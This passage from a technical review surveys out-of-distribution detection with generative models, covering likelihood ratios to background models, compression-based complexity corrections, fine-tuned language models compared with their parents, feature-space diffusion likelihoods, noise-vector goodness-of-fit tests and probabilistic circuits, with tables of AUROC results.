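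Their test imitates the gradual discovery of new bacteria. The familiar data come from ten genera known before 2011, such as *Salmonella* and *Streptococcus*, and the unfamiliar test data come from 60 genera first discovered after 2016. Both models are recurrent networks that read fragments of 250 letters. For images, the researchers used PixelCNN++. The table gives the mean AUROC over ten training runs, except for ensembles, whose figures the researchers estimated by resampling from 30 runs. The last column gives the best result among the classifier-based methods.

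| Familiar and unfamiliar data | Likelihood | Ratio | Ratio, with weight penalty | WAIC | Best classifier method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, MNIST | 0.089 | 0.973 | 0.994 | 0.221 | 0.942 |
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.095 | 0.931 | 0.930 | 0.146 | 0.946 |
| Bacterial genomes | 0.626 | 0.732 | 0.755 | 0.628 | 0.697 |

The ratio reversed both of the best-known failures on images. It improved detection less on the genomes, where it still ranked a quarter of the familiar–unfamiliar pairs in the wrong order, although the score no longer depended much on GC-content. Genera genetically farther from the familiar ones were easier to detect. WAIC, which had detected house numbers almost perfectly with Glow models in 2018, did worse than random guessing with PixelCNN++.

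For images of clothing, the counterpart of GC-content is the proportion of black pixels, which has a correlation of 0.85 with the likelihood. Handwritten digits are mostly black, so they receive high likelihoods. Their log ratios cluster around zero because the main and background models fit them about equally well, while the log ratios of clothing are mostly positive. The detector therefore identifies digits by the main model's lack of advantage over the background model. A rule that chose the better-fitting model would be close to undecided on digits, so an engineer has to set the threshold from the scores of held-out clothing images.

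#### Choosing the amount of noise

The method needs values for μ and the strength of the weight penalty, but familiar data alone aren't enough to determine which values detect unfamiliar inputs best. Ren and colleagues chose them using a different OOD dataset from the one in the final test. They used NotMNIST letters for the clothing model, greyscale CIFAR-10 images for the CIFAR-10 model, and genera discovered between 2011 and 2016 for the genome model.

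They also tried tuning without real OOD data, using clothing images with 2 percent of the pixels changed at random. This led to μ = 0.1 with a strong penalty, and an AUROC of 0.958 on handwritten digits. Their results on letters cast doubt on their conclusion that the settings are easy to tune. In the run they tabulate, the AUROC on NotMNIST ranged from 0.358 to 0.798 across nine combinations of settings, and the combination chosen with simulated data scored 0.414, which is worse than guessing.

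Rescaling the input pixel values to between −1 and 1 lowered the mean AUROC on digits from 0.994 to 0.936.

### A compressor as the alternative model

A file compressor can replace the second network. It gives simpler images shorter codes, much as generative models give them higher likelihoods. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, found a correlation between −0.90 and −0.96 between log-likelihood and compressed size across twelve image collections, for models trained on CIFAR-10. In another test, they averaged random static over larger and larger blocks of pixels until each image was a single colour. The likelihood rose at every step, although none of the images resembled a photograph.

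Their score subtracts the compressed size from the model's own score:

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) / d − L(x)

Here d is the number of values in the image, and L(x) is the size in bits of the losslessly compressed image, also divided by d. A high S marks the image as OOD. The engineer doesn't have to train a second model or choose a noise level, but still has to choose a compressor.

#### The Bayesian reading

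A lossless code can be read as a probability distribution, p₀(x) = 2^(−d·L(x)), in which images with shorter codes are more probable. The total d·S(x) is then the base-2 log-likelihood ratio of the compressor to the trained model. If the two models have equal prior probabilities, it is also the log of their posterior odds. Serrà and colleagues describe the compressor as a universal model for all kinds of images and the trained model as specialised in one kind. A simple unfamiliar image gets a high likelihood from the trained model but an even higher one from the compressor. A complicated unfamiliar image gets a low likelihood from both, but the compressor's should be higher.

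On this reading, an image is OOD when S is above zero. But a good network may also encode unfamiliar images in fewer bits than a general-purpose compressor. Suppose a photograph takes 3.5 bits per value under the model and 4.3 in compressed form, while a house number takes 2.4 and 2.6. The scores are −0.8 and −0.2, so S ranks the images correctly, but a threshold at zero would accept both as in-distribution. Serrà and colleagues evaluated only the ranking.

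#### Where complexity misleads

The table gives the AUROC for models trained on CIFAR-10. S uses the FLIF compressor, and the two-sided test is a typicality test on single images.

| Test images | Glow, likelihood | Glow, two-sided | Glow, S | PixelCNN++, likelihood | PixelCNN++, S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-colour images | 0.024 | 0.963 | 1.000 | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.083 | 0.845 | 0.950 | 0.083 | 0.929 |
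| Celebrity portraits (CelebA) | 0.621 | 0.458 | 0.863 | 0.624 | 0.776 |
| Traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.689 | 0.931 | 0.599 | 0.870 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.576 | 0.736 | 0.526 | 0.535 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.663 | 0.585 | 0.716 | 0.642 | 0.589 |
| CIFAR-10 test images | 0.564 | – | 0.618 | 0.506 | 0.514 |

S is clearly better than plain likelihood when the unfamiliar images are simpler than the familiar ones, and it also helps with portraits and traffic signs. It helps much less with CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, which contain varied photographs, some showing the same kinds of object as CIFAR-10. For PixelCNN++ on TinyImageNet, it does worse than plain likelihood.

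Some caution is needed with the other rows because Serrà and colleagues compared each test set with the model's own training images, not with held-out images from the same dataset. In the last row, S with Glow also separated new CIFAR-10 images from the training images, with an AUROC of 0.618. Part of the 0.736 on CIFAR-100 may therefore reflect memorization of the training data.

Whether the method works can also depend on the compressor. For a Glow trained on clothing, the AUROC on handwritten digits was 0.997 with FLIF, 0.841 with PNG and 0.493 with JPEG2000. A format that codes digits inefficiently makes L too large and S too small, so digits would look in-distribution. With Glow on TinyImageNet, however, S reached 0.875 with JPEG2000 and 0.716 with FLIF. One precaution is to compress each image with several formats and use the shortest code, but this made little difference in the experiments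 because FLIF nearly always produced the shortest one.

### Unfamiliar requests in dialogue systems

A voice assistant that sets alarms and reports the weather will also receive requests it has no function for. Gangal, Arora and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios and Generative Classifiers for Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection*, adapted the perturbation method to such requests. Words are not numbers, so instead of adding slight noise, they replaced some words with others. They tried drawing the replacements evenly from the vocabulary, in proportion to each word's frequency, and in proportion to the square root of that frequency. They then trained a small recurrent network on the altered sentences and used it as the background model.

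Many earlier tests created unfamiliar requests by leaving some categories out of the training data. Gangal and colleagues instead asked people to write roughly 4,600 new sentences, such as "fix a pot of coffee", that fitted none of the assistant's existing categories, known as intents. The writers saw examples of every intent and had to use grammatical, sensible English, because nonsense would have been too easy to detect. The researchers found these sentences, published as the ROSTD dataset, harder to detect than held-out categories, and the ratio outperformed earlier methods by a wider margin on them.

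Gangal and colleagues' best method combined the likelihood ratio with a mixture. They trained a network to predict a sentence given its intent, which in effect gives each intent its own language model. They then summed the likelihoods under these models, weighting each by its intent's share of the training data, and divided the sum by the background model's likelihood. Unlike the simple ratio, this generative classifier uses the intent labels, and they report that it performed better.

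### A fine-tuned language model and its parent

Developers now often build a specialised language model by fine-tuning, which means continuing the training of a general model on text from one domain. The general model, or parent, has already learned from an enormous range of text, so it can serve as a background model without any perturbed data. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, use the ratio

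S(x) = p_parent(x) / p_fine-tuned(x)

and flag a text when S is high. Both models normally use the same tokeniser, so their scores are directly comparable.

Jin and colleagues had already tried the idea with GPT-2 in 2022 and found it weaker than their own method, contrastive learning, which trains a network to place similar texts close together. Zhang and colleagues later repeated the comparison with larger parent models, chiefly Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

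#### Different kinds of text

In far OOD tests, the unfamiliar texts come from a different domain. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on posts from 20 internet newsgroups and tested it on other collections. On single sentences from film reviews, plain likelihood had an AUROC of 0.008 and the ratio had 1.000. On full-length film reviews, likelihood had an AUROC of 0.755 and the ratio again had 1.000.

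The figure for likelihood is low mostly because of text length. A text's log-likelihood is a sum over its tokens, so a short sentence nearly always gets a higher total than a long newsgroup post. The ratio removes most of this effect because both models score the same tokens. These tests are also easy for other methods. Uppaal and colleagues (2023) had already reached between 0.990 and 1.000 on them by measuring distances between a pretrained network's internal features.

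#### New topics in the same kind of text

Near-OOD tests are harder because the unfamiliar texts differ from the familiar ones only in topic. The table gives the AUROC on three collections of requests to digital assistants. Zhang and colleagues reran the earlier methods on the same data.

| Method | ROSTD | SNIPS | CLINC150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of two small networks (Gangal and colleagues) | 0.981 | 0.955 | 0.883 |
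| Contrastive learning (Jin and colleagues) | 0.990 | 0.963 | 0.902 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters, likelihood | 0.960 | 0.912 | 0.821 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters, ratio to parent | 0.994 | 0.993 | 0.917 |
| Feature distance, with intent labels | 0.998 | 0.978 | 0.982 |

Among the methods that don't use intent labels, the likelihood ratio to the parent model performs best on all three collections. On CLINC150, which has 150 intents, a method that uses the labels performs much better. Using the larger Llama 2 did not help on CLINC150, where it scored 0.915. A later survey, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), describes the ratio as a way to use the parent's broad knowledge, but doesn't test it against newer methods.

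#### Spam and short questions

Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 2 on legitimate messages and used it to detect spam. On the Enron emails, the 7-billion-parameter model's ratio raised the AUROC from 0.721 to 0.991. On text messages, it lowered the AUROC from 0.960 to 0.866. They attribute the drop to misspellings that spammers use to get past filters, which the parent also predicts badly. When they replaced the parent with a second copy of Llama 2 fine-tuned on spam, the AUROC on text messages rose to 1.000. The Neyman-Pearson lemma would suggest this improvement, since the second copy is a much better model of spam than the parent.

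The ratio failed more severely on short questions. Zhang and colleagues tested whether the ratio for MetaMath, a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned to solve mathematical problems, could separate school mathematics problems from general yes-or-no questions, such as whether the US has nuclear power plants. The AUROC was 0.054, which means that the ratio consistently ranked the general questions as more familiar than the mathematics. They argue that short questions carry too little information, but that would push the AUROC towards 0.5.

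One proposed remedy is to score the fine-tuned model's answer to the question, because a specialised model tends to answer general questions strangely, for instance by adding needless arithmetic. Scoring the answer alone was never much worse than guessing, but its AUROC ranged from 0.50 to 0.99 depending on the models and questions. Scoring the answer given the question worked better for mathematics, with an AUROC of 0.716 on the pair that had scored 0.054. For a model specialised in law, however, it reached only 0.131 on the yes-or-no questions, compared with 0.888 for the answer alone. An engineer would therefore need examples of unfamiliar questions to choose between the two scores.

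#### When the parent already knows the domain

A broad parent has usually seen text from the specialised domain. In theory, this does no harm. Suppose that the parent is an exact mixture, in which the domain has a share w and all other text has the rest:

p_parent(x) = w p_in(x) + (1 − w) p_other(x)

Dividing by p_in(x) gives

p_parent(x) / p_in(x) = w + (1 − w) · p_other(x) / p_in(x)

The left-hand side rises whenever p_other(x) / p_in(x) rises, so it ranks texts exactly as a test against all other text would. Removing the domain from the parent's training data would not improve the ranking.

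In practice, the models are not exact, and small errors can hide the difference between their likelihoods. In this idealised case, the parent's likelihood is at least w times that of the specialised model, so the specialised model's log-likelihood can exceed the parent's by at most −ln w nats on any text. This limit is 6.9 nats for a whole document if the domain makes up a thousandth of the parent's data, and 0.69 nats if it makes up half. On a text of 1,000 tokens, an average error of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 10 nats, which is larger than either limit.

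Detection then depends on the specialised model giving unfamiliar texts a much lower likelihood than the parent does, but fine-tuning rewards only a higher likelihood for familiar text. If the parent already predicts that text almost perfectly, fine-tuning has little to improve and may barely change the weights. The two models would give nearly every text, familiar or not, about the same likelihood, and the AUROC would approach 0.5. Zhang and colleagues did not vary how well the parent predicted text from the domain, so their results don't show how quickly detection deteriorates in practice.

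### Estimating the ratio with a classifier

For driving scenes, Hölle and colleagues estimate the likelihood ratio from a classifier's odds instead of from two generative models. A large pretrained vision model turns each small patch of the image into 1,024 features, and a small three-layer network uses them to estimate whether the patch shows a known or unknown kind of object.

This network cannot learn from familiar images alone, because a classifier needs at least two classes to separate. No sample of real unknown objects could be complete, so Hölle and colleagues use stand-ins called proxy outliers. They cut objects out of COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and paste them at random sizes and places into street scenes. The network estimates the ratio of the proxy outliers' density to that of familiar objects. This helps only to the extent that real unknowns resemble the proxy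 outliers more than they resemble familiar objects.

Ren and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish familiar data from randomly perturbed data. In theory, its odds estimate the same kind of ratio as their pair of generative models, though they tuned the amount of noise separately. The classifier performed much worse, with a mean AUROC of 0.455 on handwritten digits, against 0.994 for the pair, and 0.508 on house numbers, against 0.930. This is probably because the classifier only has to detect noisy pixels, and clean digits have none. The generative models have to predict the whole image, and Ren and colleagues suggest that they therefore capture more fundamental features of the data.

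#### Limiting the classifier's confidence

A classifier can also return extreme ratios for inputs unlike anything in either training set. Hölle and colleagues illustrate this with two overlapping Gaussians of variance 1, a familiar one with mean −0.4 and an unfamiliar one with mean 0.4. At x = 6, far from nearly all the training data, the exact posterior probability of the unfamiliar Gaussian is 0.992 with equal priors. They call a standard classifier overconfident at such points, although its confidence would be correct if the input must have come from one of the two Gaussians.

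Their alternative is a network that outputs an amount of evidence for each side, e_out and e_in, neither of which can be negative. The estimated ratio is

(e_out + 1) / (e_in + 1)

The ratio is 1 when there is no evidence for either "known" or "unknown", and 10 when there are nine units of evidence for "unknown" and none for "known". Training penalizes evidence for the wrong side, and in the Gaussian example the trained network outputs little evidence where there was little training data.

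Averaged over five benchmarks of road scenes, this change lowered the false-positive rate from 4.4 to 2.5 percent, at thresholds that catch 95 percent of the pixels of unknown objects. Precision improved most on real obstacles such as boxes and pallets, which differ greatly from the pasted objects. The false-positive rate on these obstacles fell from 6.6 to 1.2 percent. The change makes better use of imperfect proxy outliers but still requires them.

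### One background model for several experts

A mixture with many experts doesn't need a background model for each of them. Let p_b be one background model for the whole mixture, and give expert k the score

s_k(x) = log p_k(x) − log p_b(x)

Subtracting the background model's log-likelihood from every expert's leaves the routing unchanged, because the same amount is subtracted from each. The best score then measures how much higher the best expert's log-likelihood is than the background model's. A new expert can use the same background model if that model also suits the new source.

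When several models are fine-tuned from the same parent, that parent is a natural choice of background model. Zhang and colleagues used three experts, for mathematics, law and medicine, all derived from Llama 2. The log-likelihoods below, in nats, are invented for illustration.

| Model | A contract | A recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | −520 | −300 |
| Mathematics expert | −560 | −340 |
| Law expert | −480 | −325 |
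| Medicine expert | −530 | −315 |

The law expert scores 40 nats above the parent on the contract, so the system accepts the text and routes it to that expert. On the recipe, the medicine expert scores 10 nats above the law expert. With equal priors, the medicine expert's posterior weight would be 0.99995, and a router without a background model would choose it with high confidence. But the medicine expert scores 15 nats below the parent, so the system can reject the recipe or let the parent handle it. Zhang and colleagues suggest this kind of fallback for systems that answer both general and specialised questions, although they tested each expert separately.

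The background model can also be applied to the whole mixture, by comparing log M(x) with log p_b(x). With a suitable prior weight, this test is equivalent to adding a "none of these" component to Bayes' rule. For image experts, a compressor can serve as the shared background model with little computation. A model of perturbed data is harder to share among experts, because it has to match the background statistics of every source, such as the GC-content of each group of bacteria.

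Each expert still needs its own cut-off. If the parent already predicts legal text well but medical text badly, the law expert's log-likelihood might exceed the parent's by 5 nats on familiar legal documents, and the medicine expert's might exceed it by 50 on familiar medical ones. A shared cut-off of 20 would then reject most legal documents.

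## Testing learned features instead of raw inputs

A background model subtracts the part of an image's likelihood that comes from smooth areas and other properties common to many images. Another approach discards much of this detail before computing a likelihood. A pretrained network, the encoder, turns each image into several hundred or a few thousand numbers, called features, and a generative model learns the distribution of the features instead of the pixels.

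### Likelihood in feature space

Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* that likelihood is a sound score but fails because of properties of image space. Two photographs of the same dog can be far apart pixel by pixel if one is shifted sideways, while pictures of different things can be close if their colours and brightness match. Images in pixel space therefore cluster by colour, brightness and texture, whereas an encoder trained to recognise objects places images with similar content together.

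As a first illustration, they trained one diffusion model on CIFAR-10 images and another on features of the same images from a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier. The model of the pixels gave house numbers higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10 images, while the model of the features ranked them correctly. The full method works as follows:

1. Pass the familiar images through the encoder and keep their features z.
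2. Train a small diffusion model on these features.
3. For a new image, compute z and follow the probability-flow equation dz/dt = f(z, t) from z to a point z₁ of Gaussian noise. The log-likelihood is log p(z) = log p₁(z₁) + ∫₀¹ ∇·f(z_t, t) dt, where p₁ is the Gaussian density and the integral is the volume term.
4. Flag the image if log p(z) is below a threshold.

A set of features contains far fewer numbers than an image, so modeling it takes little computation. Training took about 12 minutes on one consumer graphics card, which could then score 1,500 sets of features per second.

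#### Nine encoders on ImageNet

The familiar images came from ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 classes. The unfamiliar ones came from four datasets: varied photographs (OpenImage-O), textures, plants and animals (iNaturalist), and images chosen to be hard to tell from ImageNet (ImageNet-O). The table gives the average AUROC over the four. The nearest-neighbour score is the distance to nearby training features. The residual score measures how much of a feature vector lies outside the main directions in which the training features vary, and ViM combines it with the classifier's outputs. The last three encoders learned without labels, so the methods that need a classifier don't apply to them.

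| Encoder | Likelihood | Likelihood given predicted class | Nearest neighbours | Residual | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 0.952 | 0.964 | 0.925 | 0.929 | 0.962 |
| Swin | 0.916 | 0.920 | 0.922 | 0.929 | 0.941 |
| DeiT | 0.829 | 0.838 | 0.855 | 0.842 | 0.853 |
| ResNet-50d | 0.832 | 0.841 | 0.897 | 0.870 | 0.892 |
| RepVGG | 0.820 | 0.834 | 0.878 | 0.842 | 0.878 |
| BiT | 0.817 | 0.828 | 0.852 | 0.841 | 0.909 |
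| DINOv2 | 0.932 | – | 0.931 | 0.922 | – |
| DINO | 0.872 | – | 0.873 | 0.900 | – |
| MAE | 0.638 | – | 0.666 | 0.655 | – |

With ViT, likelihood clearly beats the other two label-free methods, and it matches ViM when the predicted class is added. With DINOv2, likelihood matches nearest neighbours. With each of the other seven encoders, at least one simpler label-free method does better. Ding and colleagues suggest that the convolutional encoders (ResNet-50d, RepVGG and BiT) are harder to model because they produce more features, between 2,048 and 2,560 compared with ViT's 768.

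The choice of encoder matters more than the choice of score. With the MAE encoder, likelihood had an AUROC of only 0.414 on iNaturalist, which means it tended to rate those unfamiliar images as more likely than familiar ones, as pixel likelihood does with photos of house numbers. The other two scores also fell below 0.5. In a medical test with normal tissue as the familiar images and tumours as the unfamiliar ones, likelihood reached 0.894 with an encoder trained on tissue images but 0.613 with DINO, which was trained on everyday photographs.

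Ding and colleagues also trained many diffusion models on DINOv2 features, varying the models' size, learning rate and training time. The models that better fitted held-out features of familiar images were also better at detecting unfamiliar images. In pixel space, improving a model's fit can make detection worse, as Zhang and colleagues found with their copy of Glow.

#### ResNet-18 features on OpenOOD

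In 2025, Järve and colleagues tested the same idea with a variational diffusion model, which learns its own noise schedule, applied to features from ResNet-18 classifiers. They used OpenOOD, a benchmark that divides unfamiliar images into near-OOD, which resemble the familiar ones, and far-OOD, which don't. The table gives the AUROC for near-OOD, then far-OOD. "Noise density" is the Gaussian log-density of the point where the path ends, without the volume term.

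| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.873 / 0.917 | 0.762 / 0.794 | 0.522 / 0.638 |
| Noise density | 0.894 / 0.925 | 0.759 / 0.781 | 0.591 / 0.711 |
| Single Gaussian | 0.692 / 0.754 | 0.705 / 0.672 | 0.709 / 0.772 |
| Mixture of Gaussians | 0.629 / 0.648 | 0.636 / 0.751 | 0.649 / 0.658 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.906 / 0.930 | 0.802 / 0.824 | 0.816 / 0.932 |

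Both studies find that using features corrects the best-known failure. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data, feature likelihood detected images of house numbers with an AUROC of 0.933 in this study, whereas pixel likelihoods typically score about 0.1. But a nearest-neighbour method, which needs no generative model, outperformed feature likelihood in all six tests.

Results differ on large, varied image collections. Järve and colleagues found that likelihood did little better than guessing on near-OOD images for ImageNet-200, while Ding and colleagues obtained at least 0.817 on ImageNet-1K with every encoder trained on labels. Convolutional features alone can't explain the gap, because three of those encoders were also convolutional. Järve and colleagues suspect that their diffusion model was too small or undertrained for 200 classes. A single Gaussian did better, which supports this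 explanation, although the two studies also used different OOD images.

The two studies' results also differ on whether class information helps. In Ding and colleagues' tests, conditioning on the predicted class raised the AUROC by 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points. In the other study, class-conditioning made almost no difference on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and lowered the AUROC by two to three points on ImageNet-200.

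### What an encoder can discard

Suppose an encoder converts every photograph to greyscale by averaging the red, green and blue values of each pixel, then computes features from the result. Swapping the red and blue values in a familiar photograph of a red apple turns the apple blue but leaves every average unchanged, so both photographs have the same features z. Any density p(z), and therefore any ratio of densities p₁(z) / p₂(z), is equal for the two. A detector that receives only the features cannot separate them, however well its models fit.

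The chain rule for KL divergence measures the loss. Let P be the distribution of familiar images x, let Q be the distribution of unfamiliar ones, and let z be the features of x. Then

KL(Q(x) ‖ P(x)) = KL(Q(z) ‖ P(z)) + E_Q[KL(Q(x | z) ‖ P(x | z))]

The left-hand side is the average evidence for Q from an exact likelihood ratio on the pixels when the images come from Q. The first term on the right is the part of that evidence that remains in the features, and the second, which is never negative, is the part that the encoder discards. If every unfamiliar image is a familiar one with red and blue swapped, the features have the same distribution under P and Q. The first term is then zero, and any score on the features has an AUROC of 0.5.

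An exact ratio on features therefore never provides more evidence on average than an exact ratio on pixels. Encoders help in practice because the detector's densities are only estimates and Q is unknown. For instance, discarding camera noise makes the density easier to learn, and loses no evidence if the noise is the same in both sources. But the engineer has to choose the encoder without knowing which details will distinguish the unfamiliar images, and a test on features can only show whether the features are unusual, not whether the image is.

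Densities also depend on the choice of coordinates when they are computed on learned features. Järve and colleagues conjecture that there is always a transformation that makes OOD inputs uniformly distributed, in which case a density threshold is optimal. But an engineer who doesn't know p_out, the distribution of OOD inputs, couldn't tell whether a given transformation had done this.

### Testing whether an image maps to Gaussian noise

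A flow is invertible, so mapping an image to noise discards nothing. Bomatter and colleagues use this in Signal in the Noise (SITN), a detector that examines the noise vector instead of the likelihood. Their flow-matching model works directly on pixels, without an encoder. If the model is exact, a familiar image of 3,072 values maps to 3,072 independent draws from N(0, 1). A single image therefore supplies a large sample for a statistical test, which is called a goodness-of-fit test because it compares a sample with a fully specified distribution. The method has four steps:

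1. Run the flow backwards to get the noise vector z, with D values.
2. Sort the values and compute the Anderson-Darling statistic, which measures how far their distribution is from N(0, 1): A = −D − (1/D) Σ_i (2i − 1) · [ln Φ(z₍ᵢ₎) + ln(1 − Φ(z₍D+1−i₎))]. Here z₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest value and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of N(0, 1).
3. Compute the power spectrum of z, which gives the strength of its variation at each frequency, and divide the spectrum's standard deviation by its mean. The result is about 1 for independent Gaussian values and higher if z contains regular patterns.
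4. Find what share of held-out familiar images has a lower value on each statistic, and use the larger share as the OOD score.

Two artificial noise vectors show why the method needs both statistics. In the first, half of the 3,072 values are 1 and half are −1. Their squares add up to 3,072, the average for Gaussian noise, so the vector's density is typical, but A is about 552, compared with an average of 1 for Gaussian draws. The second vector consists of Gaussian draws sorted from smallest to largest. Sorting doesn't change A, which ignores order, but it concentrates the power spectrum at low frequencies, so the second statistic is far above 1.

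#### Results and failure cases

The table compares SITN with three corrected likelihoods computed from the same flows. The first is the typicality test for single images. The second is density of states estimation (DoSE), which checks whether the likelihood and its two components, the noise density and the volume term, have unusual values. The third is the compression score of Serrà and colleagues, with PNG as the compressor.

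| Trained on | Unfamiliar images | Typicality | DoSE | PNG correction | SITN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.790 | 0.802 | 0.782 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.421 | 0.432 | 0.615 | 0.671 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.954 | 0.984 | 0.729 | 0.986 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.996 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.688 | 0.717 | 0.224 | 0.910 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.656 | 0.776 | 0.077 | 0.986 |

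SITN was the best of these scores, or within 0.001 of the best, on every pair. It detected house numbers under the CelebA model, where the PNG correction ranked the images almost completely backwards. On the 19 artificial alterations of CIFAR-10 images, its average AUROC was 0.85, compared with 0.59 for likelihood.

The test was weakest at detecting changed contrast (0.60), fog (0.64) and celebrity portraits under the CIFAR-10 model (0.671). It can also raise false alarms on familiar images with large areas of a single colour. The flow fails to turn these areas into Gaussian noise, so their outlines remain visible in z and the Anderson-Darling statistic is high. Bomatter and colleagues suspect that their network's architecture causes this failure.

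The two statistics can miss other kinds of structure. Suppose the second half of z repeats the absolute values of the first half with new random signs. The values are strongly dependent, but they are still Gaussian and uncorrelated, so the vector would usually pass both tests.

Setting the false-alarm rate requires only held-out familiar images. Half of them calibrate the two statistics, and the other half calibrate the combined score. The proven guarantee is loose for small samples. With 5,000 images and 95 percent confidence, the true rate could be almost 15 percentage points above the chosen one. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the measured rates were close to the chosen ones. A poorly fitted flow doesn't raise the false-alarm rate, because the calibration uses real images. It does make missed detections more likely, and the calibration doesn't control their rate.

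### Reading a diffusion model's internal responses

Another way to use a diffusion model is to add noise to an image, let the model remove it, and measure the error. Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, show why this fails in much the same way as likelihood. For an ideal denoiser, the average error on unfamiliar images minus the average error on familiar ones is the sum of two terms. The first is the extra error from using a denoiser made for the wrong source, which is never negative. The second is the difference in how hard the two kinds of image are to denoise when each has its own ideal denoiser. In their measurements, unfamiliar house numbers were so much easier to denoise than CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 images that the first term offset only 18 to 51 percent of the second, so the house numbers had the lower error.

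DUO adds a second measurement, the sensitivity of the network's internal features to small changes in the input. Javid and colleagues give an example in which this works even though the feature values can't separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. Familiar inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, and unfamiliar ones are uniform between 2 and 2.5. The feature is φ(x) = x for familiar inputs and φ(x) = 2(x − 2) for unfamiliar ones, so it is uniform between 0 and 1 for both. For example, the familiar input 0.6 and the unfamiliar input 2.3 both have the feature 0.6. But the slope of φ is 1 for every familiar input and 2 for every unfamiliar one, which separates them perfectly. Sensitivity wouldn't help with the greyscale encoder, which responds in the same way to small changes in either apple photograph.

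In a trained diffusion model, DUO measures sensitivity as follows:

1. Add noise to the image, then shift the noisy image slightly back and forth in each of 32 random directions.
2. Record how an intermediate layer responds to each shift.
3. Add up the strength of the response in its three strongest directions (the three largest eigenvalues of the responses' covariance).

The detector uses familiar images to standardise this sum and the denoising error, then takes their weighted average. The researchers choose the layer that best separates familiar images from rotated and flipped copies, so they need no unfamiliar data to choose it.

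DUO tests one image at a time. Its AUROC averaged 0.897 over all 12 pairings of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and CelebA, compared with 0.838 for EigenScore, the best earlier method, and 0.584 for the diffusion model's likelihood. DUO took 0.28 seconds per image, and EigenScore took 9.48. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data, DUO's AUROC was 0.986 on SVHN, but with CIFAR-100 it was only 0.544 on CelebA, where another detector, DiffPath, reached 0.887.

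Results on portraits are hard to compare between papers. DiffPath's near-perfect result on CIFAR-10 and CelebA depended on how its developers resized the images, and it scores 0.885 on the same pair in Javid and colleagues' table. DUO scored 0.872 on that pair and SITN scored 0.671, but under different protocols, so these scores don't establish that DUO would beat SITN under the same one.

### Likelihoods from inside a probabilistic circuit

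A probabilistic circuit builds a distribution over many variables from simple single-variable distributions. Product nodes multiply distributions over different variables, and sum nodes form weighted mixtures, so every node is a probability distribution over some of the variables. The last node, the root, gives the likelihood of the whole input. In *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan (2026) keep the likelihoods at many nodes instead of only the root's.

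A small example shows what the root can miss. Two independent binary variables are 1 with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1.

| Input | Probability of first value | Probability of second value | Root likelihood | Share under a new source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| (1, 1) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| (0, 1) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

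The new source replaces every (1, 1) with (0, 0), which has the same root likelihood. The distribution of root likelihoods is therefore unchanged, so no test that uses only root likelihoods can detect the new source, even with a very large batch. However, the average likelihood falls from 0.820 to 0.748 at the first variable's node and rises from 0.820 to 0.892 at the second variable's node.

The detector averages the vector of node likelihoods over a batch and measures how far that average is from the vector's mean under the circuit. This mean and the covariance can be calculated exactly from the circuit, and a Gaussian approximation then gives the threshold without held-out data. The test can't separate two sources that have the same average at every chosen node.

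Bhumika K and colleagues tried the new test on five tabular datasets, treating one class as familiar and each of the others as unfamiliar. At a nominal false-alarm rate of 5 percent, it flagged 4.0 percent of unfamiliar batches containing one input, 71.6 percent of those containing ten and 98.7 percent of those containing 100. A test on the root likelihood flagged 9.0, 27.6 and 54.2 percent of the same batches. The new test is useless for single tabular inputs but much better than the root likelihood for batches of ten or 100.

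Large batches also expose errors in the circuit itself. On full-size images of handwritten digits, the test rejected 82.3 percent of batches of 1,000 familiar images, because these batches differ from the distribution that the circuit learned. Calibrating on held-out images, as SITN does, would account for this error, but the method is meant for cases where no such images are available. Bhumika K and colleagues also mention Membership Circuits, another 2026 method, which judges single inputs by combining p-values from the nodes.

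### Several experts on shared features

None of these five studies trains a separate generative model for each of several sources, using features from one encoder, and then uses the models both to route inputs and to reject unfamiliar ones. The closest attempts use classes within a single dataset instead of several sources.

In Ding and colleagues' conditional version, the encoder's classifier predicts a class, and the diffusion model then computes the likelihood of the features given that class. This resembles choosing an expert and then testing how well it fits, except that the classifier makes the choice and all classes share one threshold. One network also replaces the separate experts, so adding a source would mean retraining it.

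Järve and colleagues compare classes more directly. For each of the classifier's five most probable classes, they measure how well the diffusion model predicts added noise when conditioned on that class, then convert the five errors into weights with a softmax. A low maximum weight marks the image as OOD. On ImageNet-200, this gave an AUROC of 0.809 for near-OOD images and 0.857 for far-OOD images, far higher than likelihood achieved. On far-OOD images for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, however, likelihood did slightly better. As with Expert Gate's softmax, an image that fits all five classes badly can still receive a high maximum weight.

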